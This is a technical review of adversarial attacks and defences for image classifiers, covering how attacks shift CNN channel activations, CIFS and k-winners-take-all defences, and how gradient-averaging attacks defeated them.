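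The result under attack is partly expected because the last layer is linear, so an attack can lower the true class's score only by weakening supporting channels, strengthening opposing ones, or both. The plots show that PGD does both.

The opposing channels probably become active because they support the class that the network now predicts. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked normally trained networks and grouped the attacked training images by predicted class. Each group's average activations pointed in nearly the same direction as those of clean images of that class. An attacked automobile image that the network misclassifies as a truck therefore has roughly the same activation pattern as a clean truck image.

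Adversarial training brought activations on attacked images closer to those on clean images, raising them in channels that support the true class and lowering them in channels that oppose it. But the roughly 150 channels that stayed over-activated ranked between 350th and 512th by weight, so their activity lowers the true class's score.

### Automobiles and cats

After adversarial training, the network classified 69.0% of automobiles correctly under PGD-20 but only 16.7% of cats. For automobiles, channels with larger activations usually had larger weights. For cats, the most active channels ranked between 26th and 125th by weight, so they were not the ones that most strongly supported the "cat" class. Yan and colleagues took this as a sign that aligning activation with relevance might make a network more robust.

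The mismatch for cats is fairly mild, since rank 125 is in the top quarter of the 512 channels. Two classes are too few to link alignment with robustness, because an unrelated property would be higher in the more robust class half the time by chance. Yan and colleagues do not report a correlation between activation and weight for either class. The thesis also plots ships and frogs, but to show the effect of the defence, and it does not report a correlation for them either.

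A better test would be to calculate that correlation for all ten classes and compare it with each class's robust accuracy. With only ten classes, the correlation between the two would need to be at least about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

Other studies find the same gap between classes but do not examine channels. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports gaps of up to 40 to 50 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and similar datasets. In *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020), an adversarially trained network classified 17.6% of cats and 65.7% of cars correctly under attack. Without an attack, it classified 67.2% of cats and 93.9% of cars correctly, so part of the difficulty with cats does not come from adversarial perturbations.

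Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found that the same CIFAR-10 classes were weak across different architectures, and in normally trained networks too. They suggest that cats and dogs are hard to classify because they share many features.

Shared features could also explain the poor alignment. Suppose a fur channel has an activation of 4 on both cats and dogs, and an ear channel has an activation of 1 on cats only. The fur channel gives cats a lead of 2 over trucks if its "cat" weight exceeds its "truck" weight by just 0.5. The ear channel's "cat" weight must exceed its "dog" weight by 2 to give cats the same lead over dogs. The less active channel may therefore have the larger "cat" weight. The similarity between cats and dogs would then cause both the low robust accuracy and the poor alignment.

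This can't be the whole explanation, because automobiles share features with trucks and are still robust. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) give wheels as an example of a shared feature in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*.

### Does alignment cause robustness?

Alignment could be an effect of robustness. When a network trains on an image with the usual loss, the "cat" weight of channel k changes in proportion to

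- (1 − p) · aₖ, if the image shows a cat
- −p · aₖ, if it shows anything else

where p is the probability that the network assigns to "cat" and aₖ is the channel's activation. In adversarial training, these images are attacked ones. If attacks easily make dogs look like cats, the attacked dogs have a high p and strongly activate the channels that respond to cats. Training then lowers the "cat" weights of those very channels. For a class that attackers can't easily imitate, this happens less and the weights can follow the activations more closely.

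Research on neural collapse also suggests that alignment is not enough for robustness. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) describes what happens when training continues after a network already classifies every training image correctly. One result is that each class's weights line up with its average activations:

weight of channel k for class c ∝ (average of aₖ on class c) − (average of aₖ on all classes)

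A channel that is equally active on every class therefore gets a weight of zero, however large its activation.

Su and colleagues found this alignment both in normally trained networks, which attacks can reduce to 0% accuracy, and in adversarially trained networks. Networks trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images, were robust despite much weaker collapse.

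So a network can have close alignment without being robust, and a robust network need not show full collapse. These results are only loosely comparable with those of Yan and colleagues, because neural collapse concerns activation relative to the average over all classes. Su and colleagues also found collapse on training images but not on test images, and Yan and colleagues used test images.

### How the CIFS mask works

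To test whether alignment improves robustness, Yan and colleagues built it into the network. They inserted a CIFS module after each of the last two blocks of a ResNet-18 and trained the whole network adversarially. Each module processes an image in four steps:

1. A small auxiliary classifier, called the probe network, computes class scores from the block's output.
2. The module selects the two classes with the highest scores. During training, the true class replaces the top prediction.
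3. The module calculates the relevance of each channel to the sum of those two scores.
4. It turns the relevances into a mask of non-negative numbers and multiplies each channel by its number.

If s₁ and s₂ are the two scores and δₖ is a small amount added to channel k at every position, the channel's relevance is

gₖ = ∂(s₁ + s₂) / ∂δₖ

For a linear probe, this is proportional to the sum of the channel's weights for the two classes. The module could instead take gradients through the network's own remaining layers, but training would then require second derivatives, or third derivatives with two modules, which Yan and colleagues expected to make training unstable.

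They tried three functions for the mask:

- sigmoid: mₖ = 1 / (1 + exp(−10gₖ))
- softplus: mₖ = (1/5) · log(1 + exp(5gₖ))
- softmax: mₖ = exp(gₖ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ)

The table shows the masks these formulas give for a layer with four channels.

| Relevance | Sigmoid | Softplus | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| −0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

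The sigmoid roughly switches opposing channels off and leaves clearly supporting ones almost unchanged, which tests whether suppressing opposing channels is enough. Softplus and softmax also scale the supporting channels by their relevance, which tests whether alignment helps further. Unlike the mask in CAS, the earlier defence, none of the three can reverse a channel's sign.

The module uses two classes because attacks often push the true class into second place. Under PGD-20, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 ranked the true class first for 46.6% of images and in the top two for 71.7%. A mask based only on the top class would use the wrong class for more than half of the attacked images.

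However, the mask works differently when it uses the top two classes, say "cat" and "dog". A channel with weights of 1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog" separates them well, but its combined relevance is 0, so a softplus mask cuts it to 14% of its activation. A channel with a weight of 0.5 for both classes can't separate them, but its combined relevance is 1, so it keeps its full activation. A channel that opposes "cat" is also kept if it supports "dog" strongly enough. So the mask favours channels with high combined relevance to the two classes, which may not be the ones that support the true class.

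### Results under attack

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the end of training.

| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|
| No mask | 46.64% |
| Sigmoid mask | 49.87% |
| Softplus mask | 50.38% |
| Softmax mask | 51.23% |

Suppressing opposing channels accounts for 3.2 of the 4.6 points gained with softmax. The evidence for scaling by relevance is weaker, because the remaining 1.4 points are only about 140 of the 10,000 test images, and Yan and colleagues do not report how much results vary across repeated training runs.

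The mask suppressed the intended channels. For airplanes, the channels ranked 300 to 512 in the network without a mask had average activations above 10% of the highest channel's. With the sigmoid mask, most channels ranked 100 to 512 were below 5%.

CIFS held up much better than CAS when the attacker could choose how strongly to target the modules. Its PGD-20 accuracy stayed between 51.2% and 55.0% for every choice, with no sign of the severe gradient masking found in CAS. Under two of AutoAttack's component attacks on 2,000 images, accuracy was 46.20% with CIFS and 44.00% without it. But in 2026, Gonçalves and colleagues found that accuracy under AutoAttack was slightly lower with CIFS (43.65%) than without it (44.28%).

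The per-class results count against the idea that poor alignment explains why cats are so vulnerable. The softmax mask raised PGD-20 accuracy on cats by 5.6 points, from 16.7% to 22.3%, only one point more than the average gain across all classes. Accuracy on deer, another weak class, rose by 3.3 points from 25.5%, less than the average. If misalignment were the main reason for the 52-point gap between cats and automobiles, correcting it should have helped cats far more.

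The mask based on only the top class comes closer to aligning channels with a single class. It reached 47.24% accuracy under PGD-20, just 0.6 points above the network without CIFS, so most of the gain depends on including the second class. Using three classes gave 49.91%.

The gain in accuracy also depends on which layers have a module. Yan and colleagues observed the misalignment in the output of the last block, but adding a module only there raised PGD-100 accuracy by just 1.2 points, from 44.72% to 45.95%. Adding one only after the second-to-last block raised it by 0.1 points. Adding both raised it by 4 points, and the plots of the last block's output don't explain why the combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains.

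### Best epoch and last epoch

The results so far come from the end of training, after the usual late loss of robustness. The next table compares PGD-100 accuracy at the end of training with the best reached during training. Yan and colleagues also tested WideResNet-28-10, which has many more channels per layer, on CIFAR-10.

| Network and dataset | Last epoch, without CIFS | Last epoch, with CIFS | Best epoch, without CIFS | Best epoch, with CIFS |
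|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 44.72% | 48.70% | 49.47% | 49.76% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 47.08% | 51.51% | 54.17% | 52.03% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 45.81% | 47.49% | 47.59% | 48.36% |

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the gain from CIFS shrinks from 4 points to 0.3 at the best epoch. For WideResNet, a gain of 4.4 points becomes a loss of 2.1. CIFS seems mainly to prevent the decline late in training, which a developer can mostly avoid by saving the network at its best epoch. If misaligned channels were a basic cause of vulnerability, correcting them should also help at the best epoch.

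Yan and colleagues suggest that CIFS reduces overfitting by switching off redundant channels, and that the lost capacity may explain the WideResNet result. Wei and colleagues offer another possible explanation. They multiplied each penultimate activation by its weight for the image's class, averaged the results within each class, and measured how much the classes overlapped. One network was most robust at epoch 108 of 200. The overlap between its classes grew until that epoch and had fallen sharply by the end of training. They argue that features shared between classes help a network resist attacks, but that training eventually removes them because they also raise the scores of wrong classes.

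A mask based on two classes favours the channels those classes share, so CIFS may slow this loss, though neither paper tests this. Slowing the loss would explain why including the second class helps and why the gain appears late in training. It would also mean that CIFS works by preserving shared channels rather than by aligning channels with the true class.

### Training with TRADES

Yan and colleagues also combined CIFS with two variants of adversarial training. With friendly adversarial training, which gradually strengthens the training attacks, CIFS raised the PGD-100 accuracy of ResNet-18 from 45.35% to 49.52%. With TRADES, CIFS lowered accuracy from 48.83% to 43.65%.

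TRADES without CIFS was as robust as ordinary adversarial training with CIFS, which reached 48.70%. Yan and colleagues don't explain why combining TRADES with CIFS fails. Su and colleagues found that TRADES networks are robust with little neural collapse, which suggests that TRADES may rely on an arrangement of activations that the CIFS mask disrupts.

### A different network

The mask is present throughout training, so the network adapts to it. Yan and colleagues found that with a softplus or softmax mask, the network came to rely on a few channels with large positive or negative weights. Most other channels had weights near zero and were rarely active. The softmax mask encourages this because its values add up to 1 over the whole layer, so a channel can keep much of its activation only if its relevance is far above that of most others.

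In these networks, the channel with the largest weight was also the most active, partly because the mask multiplies activations by a function of relevance. The network with higher robust accuracy also uses far fewer channels than an ordinary one, so its robustness doesn't show that misalignment made the ordinary network vulnerable. A control network restricted to equally few channels, chosen without regard to relevance, would separate the effect of alignment from that of reduced capacity.

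Yan and colleagues conclude that their experiments verify the hypothesis, but acknowledge that it remains "difficult to explicitly, not intuitively, explain why the adjustment of channels improves robustness". Yan repeats this admission in the thesis a year later.

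## Which channels an attack works through

CAS and CIFS can't show which channels an attack uses in an ordinary network. Several groups have studied this more directly by comparing each channel's activation before and after an attack. Coppola and Lee (2024) went further in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations* by putting attacked channels into the features of clean images and measuring how much accuracy fell.

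The comparisons show that attacks weaken channels that support the original class and strengthen channels that support the wrong one. The swaps show that a few first-layer channels can be enough to break a network, but they aren't necessarily the most active ones.

### Channels of the original and target classes

Bau and colleagues had used ablations to identify the channels that each scene class depends on. They then examined those channels under a targeted C&W attack, in which the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance. In one example, the attack made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom. It lowered activations in the snow, mountain, house and tree channels most important to "ski resort". It also raised activations in the bed, head and sofa channels important to "bedroom", in parts of the picture that contained none of these.

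They then attacked 1,000 images with various target classes and measured the absolute change in each channel's peak activation, its highest value at any position. The channels most important to the original and target classes changed the most. The attack therefore disturbs the channels whose removal does the most damage, which links the ablation results to adversarial vulnerability.

An absolute change doesn't distinguish a rise from a fall, so the evidence on direction comes from the single example. The measure also favours channels with a wide range of activations. Even so, the attack seems to work through both active and quiet channels, since the "bedroom" channels are presumably quiet on a picture of a ski slope. Bai and colleagues saw quiet channels switch on, and the result suggests that many of these belong to other classes.

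Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, measured the balance between weakening the original class and strengthening the target. They divided each attacked ImageNet picture into small squares and removed the perturbation from one square at a time. For each square, they recorded how much the true class's score rose (d₀) and how much the target's score fell (dₜ). The balance is

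r = log₂(dₜ / d₀)

If r is above 1, the perturbation in that square raises the target's score more than twice as much as it lowers the true class's score. If r is below −1, the perturbation lowers the true class's score more than twice as much as it raises the target's. Between −1 and 1, the two effects are similar in size.

The balance between raising the target class's score and lowering the true class's score varied from picture to picture. An attack that changed the prediction from howler monkey to paper towel mainly raised the target's score. One that changed it from rhinoceros beetle to ambulance mainly lowered the true class's score, and one that changed it from catamaran to container ship did both. Xu and colleagues found such balanced perturbations where the two classes depend on the same part of the picture.

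They also confined an attack to the regions that mattered most for the true class. Changing the classification from flatworm to knot then took a peak distortion of 1.2 instead of 0.25. Disturbing only the evidence for the true class was therefore inefficient, though this may be less true of an untargeted attack, which can succeed with any wrong class.

Xu and colleagues saw the same two effects in individual channels of a ResNet-152. When an attack changed the prediction from table lamp to couch, a channel in the last block that responds to lamps weakened and one that responds to sofas strengthened. Channels that fit the original class don't always change. When an attack changed the prediction from airliner to seashore, an early channel that responds to blue stayed active, since sky and sea are both blue.

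They also ranked the channels in each layer by sensitivity, defined as the change in the area where a channel's activation is in its own top 5%. The most sensitive channels usually matched recognisable concepts better than randomly chosen channels did, especially in deep layers. The 5% threshold has the opposite bias from the 1% threshold that Bai and colleagues used, because it captures changes in strong responses but misses a quiet channel that becomes faintly active.

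*Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve...* (Granda, Tuytelaars and Oramas, 2020) studied a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. It used a regression to select the few channels whose activations best predicted each class. Under attack, the activations of these channels moved towards their typical values for the target class. This held even for a set of only 20 to 40 channels relevant to the class on both clean and attacked images.

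Randomly chosen channels showed no such shift, but this is a weak control because those channels couldn't separate the classes on clean images either. They may have changed just as much without moving towards any class. Granda and colleagues selected channels for how well they predict a class, so some of the shift towards the target class is expected once the network predicts that class.

### Strong outputs that stay the same

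One example suggests that attacks do not work mainly through the most active channels. If they did, those channels should change the most. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles* (Cantareira, Mello and Paulovich, 2021) used PGD to make MobileNetV2, a compact network trained on ImageNet, classify a giant panda as a kelpie, a breed of dog, with 99% confidence.

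The internal responses to the clean and attacked pictures stayed similar through most of the network, then diverged abruptly in one late block. In the layer where they diverged, the highest outputs stayed the same while mid-range outputs changed. Four of the 20 channels that changed most also had strong outputs, two of them stronger on the clean picture and two on the attacked one.

This result comes from one picture and one layer. The layer has no ReLU, so the researchers ranked its channels by the total absolute size of their outputs. The perturbation budget was 0.3, the same as in their experiment on handwritten digits. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is nearly ten times the usual 8/255.

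The digit experiment gave a similar result. An attack made a small network classify a 0 as a 9. In a layer of 16 channels, four changed in the direction that separates an average 0 from an average 9, and these were not the most active channels for either class. Other channels changed a lot, but not in that direction. Cantareira and colleagues warn that a large change in a channel doesn't prove that it caused the error, and that high activation doesn't necessarily mean strong influence.

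### How far each channel moves

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, measured these changes over whole datasets. They use "neuron" for a channel, and define its sensitivity as the average absolute difference between its clean and attacked outputs:

σₖ = average over images of (1/n) · ‖fₖ(x) − fₖ(x′)‖₁

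where x is the clean image, x′ the attacked one and n the number of positions in the channel.

Sensitivity here measures how far an attack moves a channel. *One Neuron to Fool Them All* (2020) uses the word for a different quantity: a neuron is more sensitive if a smaller change to its output alone would cause a misclassification. That quantity corresponds to the last column of the table for the four-channel example.

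Zhang and colleagues asked whether the channels most sensitive to an attack also contribute most to the wrong prediction. They made targeted attacks on a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and calculated how much each channel in the penultimate layer contributed to the target class (its activation under attack times its weight for that class). The rank correlation between sensitivity and contribution ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 across the ten target classes and averaged 0.43. In a ResNet-18 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, the correlation exceeded 0.35 for more than 85% of classes.

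Some of this correlation is automatic, because an attack that raises a channel from zero to a high value increases both its sensitivity and, when the weight is positive, its contribution. A channel that supported the original class can weaken the correlation, because if it falls sharply, it is sensitive but contributes little to the target class. We can therefore infer little from the correlation about how much of the damage comes from weakening the original class.

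The same study contains indirect evidence that attacks activate channels with small outputs on clean inputs. Zhang and colleagues also divided each channel's change under attack by the size of its clean output. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, with an attack budget of 8/255, this ratio averaged 1.88 before the ReLU and 15.83 after it.

After the ReLU, a channel that falls to zero everywhere has a ratio of exactly 1, because it loses all of its original output and can't go lower. A ratio above 1 must therefore come from increases. An average near 16 means that some channels rose to many times their clean size, although a few channels with almost no clean output could account for much of that average.

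Zhang and colleagues conclude that ReLU layers amplify the error. But a ReLU can't enlarge the difference between two numbers, so the ratio of error to clean output must rise because the clean output shrinks. Suppose a channel has clean values of −1 and 0.1 at two positions, and an attack raises the first to 1. Before the ReLU, the change is 2 and the absolute clean values sum to 1.1, so the ratio is about 1.8. After it, the change is 1 and the clean values sum to 0.1, so the ratio is 10.

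Adversarial training reduced the ratio after the ReLU to 8.24 and the ratio before it to 0.66. It also made channels less sensitive throughout the layers examined.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether sensitive channels matter by multiplying the outputs of the most sensitive 10% by a factor below 1. At a factor of about 0.7, accuracy on clean images collapsed, while shrinking the same number of less sensitive channels had little effect. At 0.95, accuracy on clean images was about the same whichever group was shrunk, but shrinking the sensitive channels left the network more robust to attacks than shrinking the others.

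Sensitive channels thus matter for ordinary classification as well as under attack. They may also tend to be highly active, because sensitivity is an absolute change, and a channel with outputs ten times larger can easily change ten times more. If so, this gives some support to the idea that attacks work through active channels. Comparing sensitivity with clean activation would settle whether sensitive channels are highly active, but the paper doesn't do this. Larger outputs could also explain why shrinking the sensitive channels did more damage.

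Zhang and colleagues ran a training experiment that separates the effect of choosing sensitive channels from the effect of stabilising channels in general. During adversarial training, they penalised differences between the activations on clean and attacked images. The table shows accuracy for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

| Channels under the penalty | Clean images | PGD-10 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 37.4% | 13.4% |
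| Most sensitive 10% | 86.0% | 39.6% | 15.3% |
| All | 85.2% | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| Random 10% | 83.5% | 35.5% | 13.8% |

Stabilising the most sensitive channels worked best, but the gain under PGD-10 was only 2.2 points. If attacks worked mainly through these few channels, stabilising them might help more. However, the penalty only reduces the changes in these channels, and the attacker can still use the others.

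### Swapping attacked channels into clean images

A channel that changes under attack may have caused the error or merely changed alongside the channels that did. To separate these possibilities, Coppola and Lee computed a layer's output for a clean image and for its attacked version, replaced selected channels in the clean output with the same channels from the attacked output, and passed the result through the rest of the network.

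Let h be the clean output, h′ the attacked output and Φ the set of channels to swap. The mixture is

h^Φ = m · h + (1 − m) · h′

where m is 0 for the channels in Φ and 1 for all others. If g is the remaining part of the network, the two measures of damage are

effect on scores = average of ‖g(h) − g(h^Φ)‖₂

effect on accuracy = 1 − accuracy on the mixtures

The experiments used only test images that the network had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. The swaps took place in the first convolutional layer of three ordinarily trained networks. The attack, an improved version of PGD called Auto-PGD, reduced all three networks to 0% accuracy when every channel was attacked. The table shows the damage from the worst combinations.

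| Network and images | Channels in the layer | Channels swapped | Largest fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten 3s and 7s | 16 | 7 | more than 70 points |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 1 | 19 points |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 3 | 98 points |
| EfficientNetV2, Imagenette | 32 | 4 | more than 50 points |

Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. In the ResNet-20, swapping most of the 560 possible sets of three channels out of 16 did little damage, but swapping a handful of them nearly destroyed the network's accuracy. With seven channels swapped, most combinations did serious damage, but some still did almost none. An attack's effect on this layer is therefore spread very unevenly across its channels.

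Swapping the worst triple of channels lowered accuracy by 98 points. No single channel lowered it by more than 19, so the three separate effects add up to 57 points at most. This could happen even if the channels' effects on the margin simply add. If an image has a margin of 2.0 and each of three swaps lowers it by 0.8, no single swap changes the prediction, but all three together lower the margin by 2.4, which is enough to change the prediction.

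The channels that did the most damage when swapped in triples also did the most damage when swapped alone, and the ranking stayed fairly stable as the number of swapped channels grew.

Coppola and Lee repeated the test on the ResNet-20 with two other attacks: the version of C&W that measures a perturbation by its Euclidean length, and HopSkipJump, which uses only the network's outputs. Both reduced accuracy to below 2% when all channels were attacked, but swaps caused comparable damage only when they included nearly all 16 channels. The combinations of channels that changed the scores most were largely the same as under Auto-PGD.

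Coppola and Lee suggest that the other two attacks spread their perturbations over more channels. Another possible reason is that these attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error, while Auto-PGD raises the loss as far as the perturbation budget allows. Suppose a minimal attack lowers a margin from 2.0 to −0.01. Leaving out any channel that contributed more than 0.01 to that drop restores the correct prediction. Auto-PGD may lower the margin far below zero, so a few channels can be enough to cause an error. This would explain why accuracy differed so much between attacks even though the rankings by score agreed.

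These swaps show which attacked channels are sufficient to cause an error. A test of which are necessary would start from a fully attacked image and restore selected channels to their clean values. The ResNet-20 experiments already include this case, because swapping in 13 attacked channels is the same as restoring the other three. Coppola and Lee ran all such combinations but do not analyse them as a test of necessity. If restoring the worst triple corrected the classification of most images, that would be much stronger evidence that the attack depends on those channels.

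### Why a large kernel is not a large activation

To find out what makes a channel vulnerable, Coppola and Lee compared the ranking with properties of each channel's kernel, the grid of weights in its filter. Channels with larger kernel norms (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) tended to do more damage.

Their explanation is that large weights amplify the attacker's noise. A perturbation η changes the response of a filter with weights w by w · η, and the largest possible change for an η of a given length is proportional to the norm of w.

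Activation magnitude depends on the image as well as the weights. For example, a filter with weights of 5 and −5 on two neighbouring pixels has a response of zero on a uniform grey patch where both pixels are 0.5. An attacker who raises the first pixel by 0.03 and lowers the second by 0.03 changes the response by 0.3. A filter with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 has one tenth the kernel norm and a response of 0.5 on the same patch, but changing each pixel by up to 0.03 can change its response by at most 0.03.

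The correlation with kernel norm is therefore not evidence that high activation makes a channel vulnerable, and it may not show that a large norm does either. The standard ResNet-20 applies batch normalisation after the first convolution, which removes the effect of multiplying a whole filter by a constant. In such a network, a larger norm would have to reflect something else about the filter, such as a pattern of weights that responds to fine detail.

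The sample is also small. The ResNet-20 has only 16 channels in this layer. The plots show each channel once for every number of swapped channels from 1 to 15, but repeating the ranking doesn't add new kernels. Coppola and Lee call for tests on more networks and datasets.

### A swap that would test high activation directly

The first layer is a poor place to test whether attacks work through highly active channels. Its filters act directly on pixels, so the attack budget tightly limits how much their responses can change. If the absolute weights of a filter add up to 3, a budget of 8/255 can change its response by at most about 0.09. A first-layer channel is vulnerable when later layers amplify these small changes into large ones. By the last layer, the changes can be many times larger than the clean activations, and only the class weights determine their effect on the scores.

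The damaging channels also vary more between images in late layers. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks with different target classes disturbed similar channels in the early layers but different ones near the output. A ranking averaged over all images, like the one for the ResNet-20, can therefore identify vulnerable channels in the first layer. It could miss them in the last layer, because the channels that change a prediction from cat to dog differ from those that change one from ship to truck.

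A direct test would use the penultimate layer and rank the channels by their activation on each clean image. The researcher would swap in the attacked versions of the most active 5%, for example, then do the same with the least active 5% and a random 5%. The linear classifier makes the result easy to calculate. If dₖ is the difference between a channel's weights for the true class and a rival, and a′ₖ is its attacked activation,

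margin after the swap = clean margin + Σ dₖ · (a′ₖ − aₖ)

with the sum running over the swapped channels.

In the four-channel example, suppose an attack lowers channel 1 from 4 to 3 and channel 2 from 2 to 1, and raises channel 4 from 0 to 1. The margin falls by 2.6, from 2.0 to −0.6. Using the attacked values for only the two most active channels, 1 and 2, lowers the margin by 1.1 to 0.9, while using them for only the two quietest, 3 and 4, lowers it by 1.5 to 0.5. Neither pair is enough to cause the error, but restoring either pair to its original values in the attacked image would correct it.

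If the high-activation hypothesis is correct, replacing the most active channels' clean values with their attacked values should cause most of the errors, and restoring their clean values should prevent most of them. A fair comparison would also report how much each group of channels changed, since active channels can decrease by more. A second attack that kept the active channels close to their clean values could test whether attacks can also work through other channels.

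### Attacks aimed at important features

Attacks that disturb selected internal features provide another kind of evidence. A feature here is usually a channel's value at one position. Researchers judge these attacks by how well they transfer, meaning how often images made to fool one network also fool another.

*Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that weights features by their gradient for the true class, averaged over many partly masked copies of the picture. The paper compares it with an attack that uses activation size, weakening features above the average across channels and strengthening those below it. A third attack disturbs all features regardless of importance. The table shows how often each attack fooled a network it wasn't made for, on ImageNet pictures with a budget of 16/255.

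| Network used to make the attack | Network attacked | Gradient importance | Activation size | No weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | 71.4% | 31.5% | 38.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-50 | 71.8% | 52.8% | 56.4% |
| ResNet-152 | Inception-v3 | 85.3% | 60.7% | 64.5% |
| VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | 95.7% | 76.1% | 73.6% |

Weighting by gradient importance did best in every comparison between these three attacks, including those not shown. Weighting by activation size usually did worse than no weighting, except when VGG-16 was the source. The attacks differ in more than their weighting, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of activation size, but they are evidence against using high activation to identify the features that different networks rely on.

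How well an attack transfers to other networks also depends on the layer it targets. Wang and colleagues found that attacks on middle layers transferred best. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) reports that the attacks that transferred best disturbed features throughout the network. By contrast, *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (2020) reports that an attack aimed at the output mainly disturbed the last few layers of the network it was designed on and had little effect inside another network. The changes that standard attacks cause in the penultimate layer may therefore be partly specific to the attacked network.

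Adversarial pictures can be specific to the model they were made to fool. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of such attacks, a basic iterative attack similar to PGD fooled a ResNet-50 on 99.6% of pictures. The same altered pictures fooled a VGG-16 only 36.5% of the time and a vision transformer 7.5% of the time. Some published transfer attacks also did no better than established ones when all were tested under the same conditions.

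## Defences that keep or damp the largest activations

A network might resist attacks by keeping only its largest activations, if those carried the most reliable evidence about an image. Two well-known defences work roughly this way, although both eventually failed. Other methods instead damp the largest activations during training, so that the network can't depend on a few of them. CAS selects channels by their class weights rather than by the size of their activations, so it belongs to neither group.

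### Two rules that favour large activations

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced the ReLU with a rule that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets all others to zero:

φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest values of y, and 0 otherwise

Here y contains the layer's outputs for every channel and position, so a channel can be kept at one position and set to zero at another. The developer chooses a fraction γ, usually 0.1 or 0.2, and k is that fraction of the layer's size.

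Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) makes a random selection instead. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, added it to networks that were already trained. For each layer, SAP draws r activations with replacement, and the chance of drawing activation hⱼ each time is

pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σ |hᵢ|

An activation survives if SAP draws it at least once, which happens with probability

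qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)^r

SAP divides each activation it keeps by qⱼ and sets the others to zero. The table shows both rules applied to a layer of five activations, with k = 2 and r = 5.

| Activation | After k-winners-take-all | Chance of surviving SAP | Value if it survives SAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 97% | 5.16 |
| 2.1 | 2.1 | 69% | 3.03 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 67% | 2.97 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 38% | 2.39 |
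| 0 | 0 | 0% | none |

K-winners-take-all relies more on large activations than SAP does, because it always removes the small ones. SAP usually drops the 0.9, but scales it up to 2.39 when it keeps it, so the average over many draws is still 0.9.

Xiao and colleagues wanted a function that "purposely invalidates" the gradient, and Dhillon and colleagues wanted randomness that an attacker could not predict. Favouring large activations let SAP add this randomness without losing much accuracy on clean images. Neither defence was originally designed to test whether large activations are reliable.

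### The first results

Xiao and colleagues tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several attacks and reported the lowest accuracy across the attacks. With ordinary training, k-winners-take-all at γ = 0.1 raised this accuracy from 0% to 13.1% but lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.6 percentage points. With adversarial training, it raised the lowest accuracy from 43.6% to 50.7% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points.

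Dhillon and colleagues found that SAP lowered a ResNet-20's accuracy on clean images from 89.8% to 83.3%. Under an iterative attack that could change each pixel by up to 4 levels out of 255, the network's accuracy was 31.0% without SAP and 76.7% with it.

Dhillon and colleagues also tested SAP on adversarial images made on the undefended network. Accuracy was only 50.8%, compared with 76.7% when the attacker computed gradients through SAP, so an attacker did much better by ignoring the defence. Dhillon and colleagues explained that attacks on SAP are noisier and take more computation. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the 76.7% partly measured how hard it was to find adversarial images.

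They also tried dropout, which ignores activation size, and found that it gave little protection. At the time, this looked like evidence that SAP worked because it favoured large activations.

### Why k-winners-take-all misled attackers

Suppose the five activations in the table feed directly into a linear classifier, with a weight difference of 1 for the second and −1 for the third. With a ReLU, these two contribute 2.1 − 2.0 = 0.1 to the margin. If an attacker lowers the second to 2.04 and raises the third to 2.06, their contribution becomes −0.02, a change of only 0.12.

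With k-winners-take-all, the second activation is kept at first and contributes 2.1 to the margin. After the same small perturbation, the third activation replaces it and contributes −2.06, so the margin drops by 4.16. The gradient at the original input does not reflect this drop, because the third activation has no effect on the output until it enters the top two.

Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer, even small changes to the input are very likely to alter which activations are kept. In a deep network, this can cause further changes in later layers. The output therefore jumps suddenly between small regions of input space, and the gradient applies only within the region that contains the current image.

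Tramèr and colleagues found jumps of this kind in the released networks within perturbations of 0.1% of the pixel range. They first ran PGD for 400 steps, compared with 20 to 40 in the original tests. The loss fluctuated widely, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step. This smooths out the jumps and shows which direction raises the loss over a wider area. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

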